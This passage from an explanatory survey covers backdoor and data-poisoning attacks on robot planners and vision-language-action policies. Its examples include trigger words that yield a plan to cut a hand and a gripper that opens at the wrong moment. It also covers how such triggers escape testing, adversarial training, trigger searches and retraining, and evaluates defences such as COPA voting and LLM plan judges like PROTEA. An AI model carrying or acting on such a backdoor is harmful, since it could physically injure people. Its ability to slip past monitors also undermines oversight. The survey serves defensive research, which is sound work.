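In tests on seven models, a trigger word in the request produced the attacker's plan at least 97.3% of the time. Without a trigger word, the plans were harmless at least 99.4% of the time. In a demonstration with toy props, a real robot asked to serve an apple followed a plan that ended with cutting a hand. In October, DeGeurin (2026) reported on the work in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*.

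### Why tests miss a trigger

The earlier rule that finding a failure takes about $3/p$ episodes assumes that the failure can happen during testing. If the trigger never appears, the developer will never see the failure, however many episodes they run. The failure predictor of Uesato and colleagues has the same limitation, because it chooses among ordinary starting situations.

A tester could look for a backdoor by adding strange objects or words, but this works best against crude backdoors. When Al Nahian and colleagues planted ten hand-picked trigger words in one planner, unrelated words also set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. With ten triggers chosen by their own optimisation method, unrelated words set it off at most 2.5% of the time. A tester could also miss the DropVLA backdoor despite using the right circle, because the policy almost always behaved normally when the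 circle was in the middle of the image.

Adversarial training usually covers small changes to any part of an observation, whereas a trigger can be a large change to a small part. Suppose the training allows each pixel to change by up to 0.004 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the trigger changes nine pixels by 0.5. Each of those changes is 125 times the limit, so neither this training nor a certificate for the same limit covers the trigger. If the attacker controls the training environment, the policy would also keep receiving triggered observations with false rewards, so it could learn the backdoor while learning to resist small changes.

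### Protecting the training process

Rathbun and colleagues recommend isolated training systems because keeping attackers away from training would prevent poisoning altogether. Isolation works only if the people who run the training are honest, so it would not stop the stronger attacker in *TrojDRL*, who is the company hired to train the policy.

For policies that learn from recordings, Xu and colleagues suggest tracking where each recording came from and filtering out near-identical recordings that contain an unusual number of safety-critical actions. They have not tested either measure, and a filter might be too weak if it misses even one or two poisoned recordings in 432.

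Clean training data may not be enough to prevent backdoors either. *AttackVLA* (2025) noted that all existing backdoor attacks on vision-language-action models worked by poisoning data, but *FlipVLA* (2026) describes an attack that works solely by flipping bits, which no check of the training data would prevent.

### Searching for triggers

Neural Cleanse, a method developed for image classifiers, examines the trained network and needs no training data. For each possible action, it searches for a small pattern that makes the network choose that action on almost any input. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor.

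In *Breakout*, Kiourti and colleagues found that the method recovered something close to the planted patch when the patch triggered one particular action. It failed when they trained the policy to act randomly on seeing the patch, because no single action stood out. The method also relies on a short list of possible actions, which a robot with continuous motor commands doesn't have. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that planting many triggers weakens searches designed for a single trigger, but they left tests of defences to future work.

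A related method, activation clustering, groups training inputs by the network's internal activity and looks for a group that doesn't belong. It needs the training data, and it failed on the *Breakout* policy. Kiourti and colleagues say it failed because poisoned states made up too small a share of the data to form their own group. Even in a sample where 10% of the images were poisoned, splitting the images into two groups left the poisoned ones mixed with ordinary ones.

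### Cleaning by further training

If a developer tries to remove a backdoor by training the policy further in a clean environment, the policy never visits states that contain the trigger. The training can therefore weaken the backdoor only as a side effect of changing parameters that the policy uses in both triggered and ordinary states.

Kiourti and colleagues also point out that going back to the original environment may bring in more poisoned states, and that ordinary supervised retraining needs a list of correct actions, which reinforcement learning doesn't provide. For robot models trained on demonstrations, Xu and colleagues cite an attack called INFUSE, which places the backdoor in parts of the network that fine-tuning changes little, so it survives later training.

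A developer who has already recovered the trigger is in a better position, because training could then include triggered states with honest rewards.

### Robust estimates of reward

Another approach is to learn from the median or a trimmed average of the rewards, which a few extreme values can't move far. This assumes the attacker controls only a minority of the rewards for any given action. In the delivery robot example, the attacker alters the reward for every fast trip, so the median is wrong too. An attacker planting a backdoor can do the same by altering the reward every time the trigger appears.

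Trimming can also remove real accidents. Suppose the robot slips on 5 of 100 fast trips, each time losing 50 points instead of earning 10. Discarding the five lowest and five highest rewards removes every slip and raises the route's estimated value from 7 to 10.

Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that SleeperNets can produce unusually large false rewards and that a scan for outliers might then expose the attack. The TrojDRL attack kept its false rewards within the game's normal range.

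Some defences for policies that learn from fixed recordings come with proofs. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites several defences against corrupted data, including COPA, which splits the recordings into groups, trains a separate policy on each group and lets the policies vote. Each poisoned recording belongs to one group, so it can change at most one vote. If 50 policies vote 30 to 20 for braking, an attacker has to change five votes to force a tie, so four poisoned recordings can't alter the decision. The drawback is that each policy learns from far less data. If DropVLA's 432 recordings were split among 50 policies, each would learn from eight or nine.

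### Checking plans before the robot acts

Checking a robot's proposed actions doesn't require knowing the trigger, because the check depends only on what the robot is about to do. Safety filters share this advantage, but they need a definition of what is unsafe. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a second language model as the judge. The judge goes through the robot's plan one step at a time and records how each step changes the relevant objects. This is meant to catch harm that no single step reveals, such as pouring bleach into a cup and serving coffee in the same cup many steps later. The method assumes that the judge has no backdoor and that its description of the room is correct.

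Altaweel and colleagues tested six language models as judges on household plans, after inserting harmful steps into some of the plans. The table compares PROTEA with judging the whole plan at once for three of these models. Precision is the share of alarms that were justified, and recall is the share of harmful plans caught.

| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA |
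|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 81% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 75% | 86% | 86% |
| Grok-3-mini | 93% | 69% | 96% | 95% |

For these models, PROTEA caught no more harmful plans and raised more false alarms, such as treating a walk towards a rubbish bin as suspicious. When the other three models judged whole plans, Phi-4 and Mixtral caught only about half of the harmful ones and LLaMA 3.3 caught 79%. PROTEA raised all three figures substantially. All six models are well behind the best available in late 2026, so a current model might judge better.

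False alarms would matter more in a real home, where harmful plans are rare. If one plan in 1,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly stops 5% of the harmless ones, about 98% of its alarms would be false. The test plans also didn't come from a backdoored planner, so the results don't directly measure how well PROTEA would stop the MuTRAP attack.

Checking a plan can't stop an attack like DropVLA, in which the plan is fine but the gripper opens at the wrong moment. For such attacks, Xu and colleagues propose checking each safety-critical command against the robot's recent state or the forces on it, and delaying commands that don't fit. They have not tested this either.
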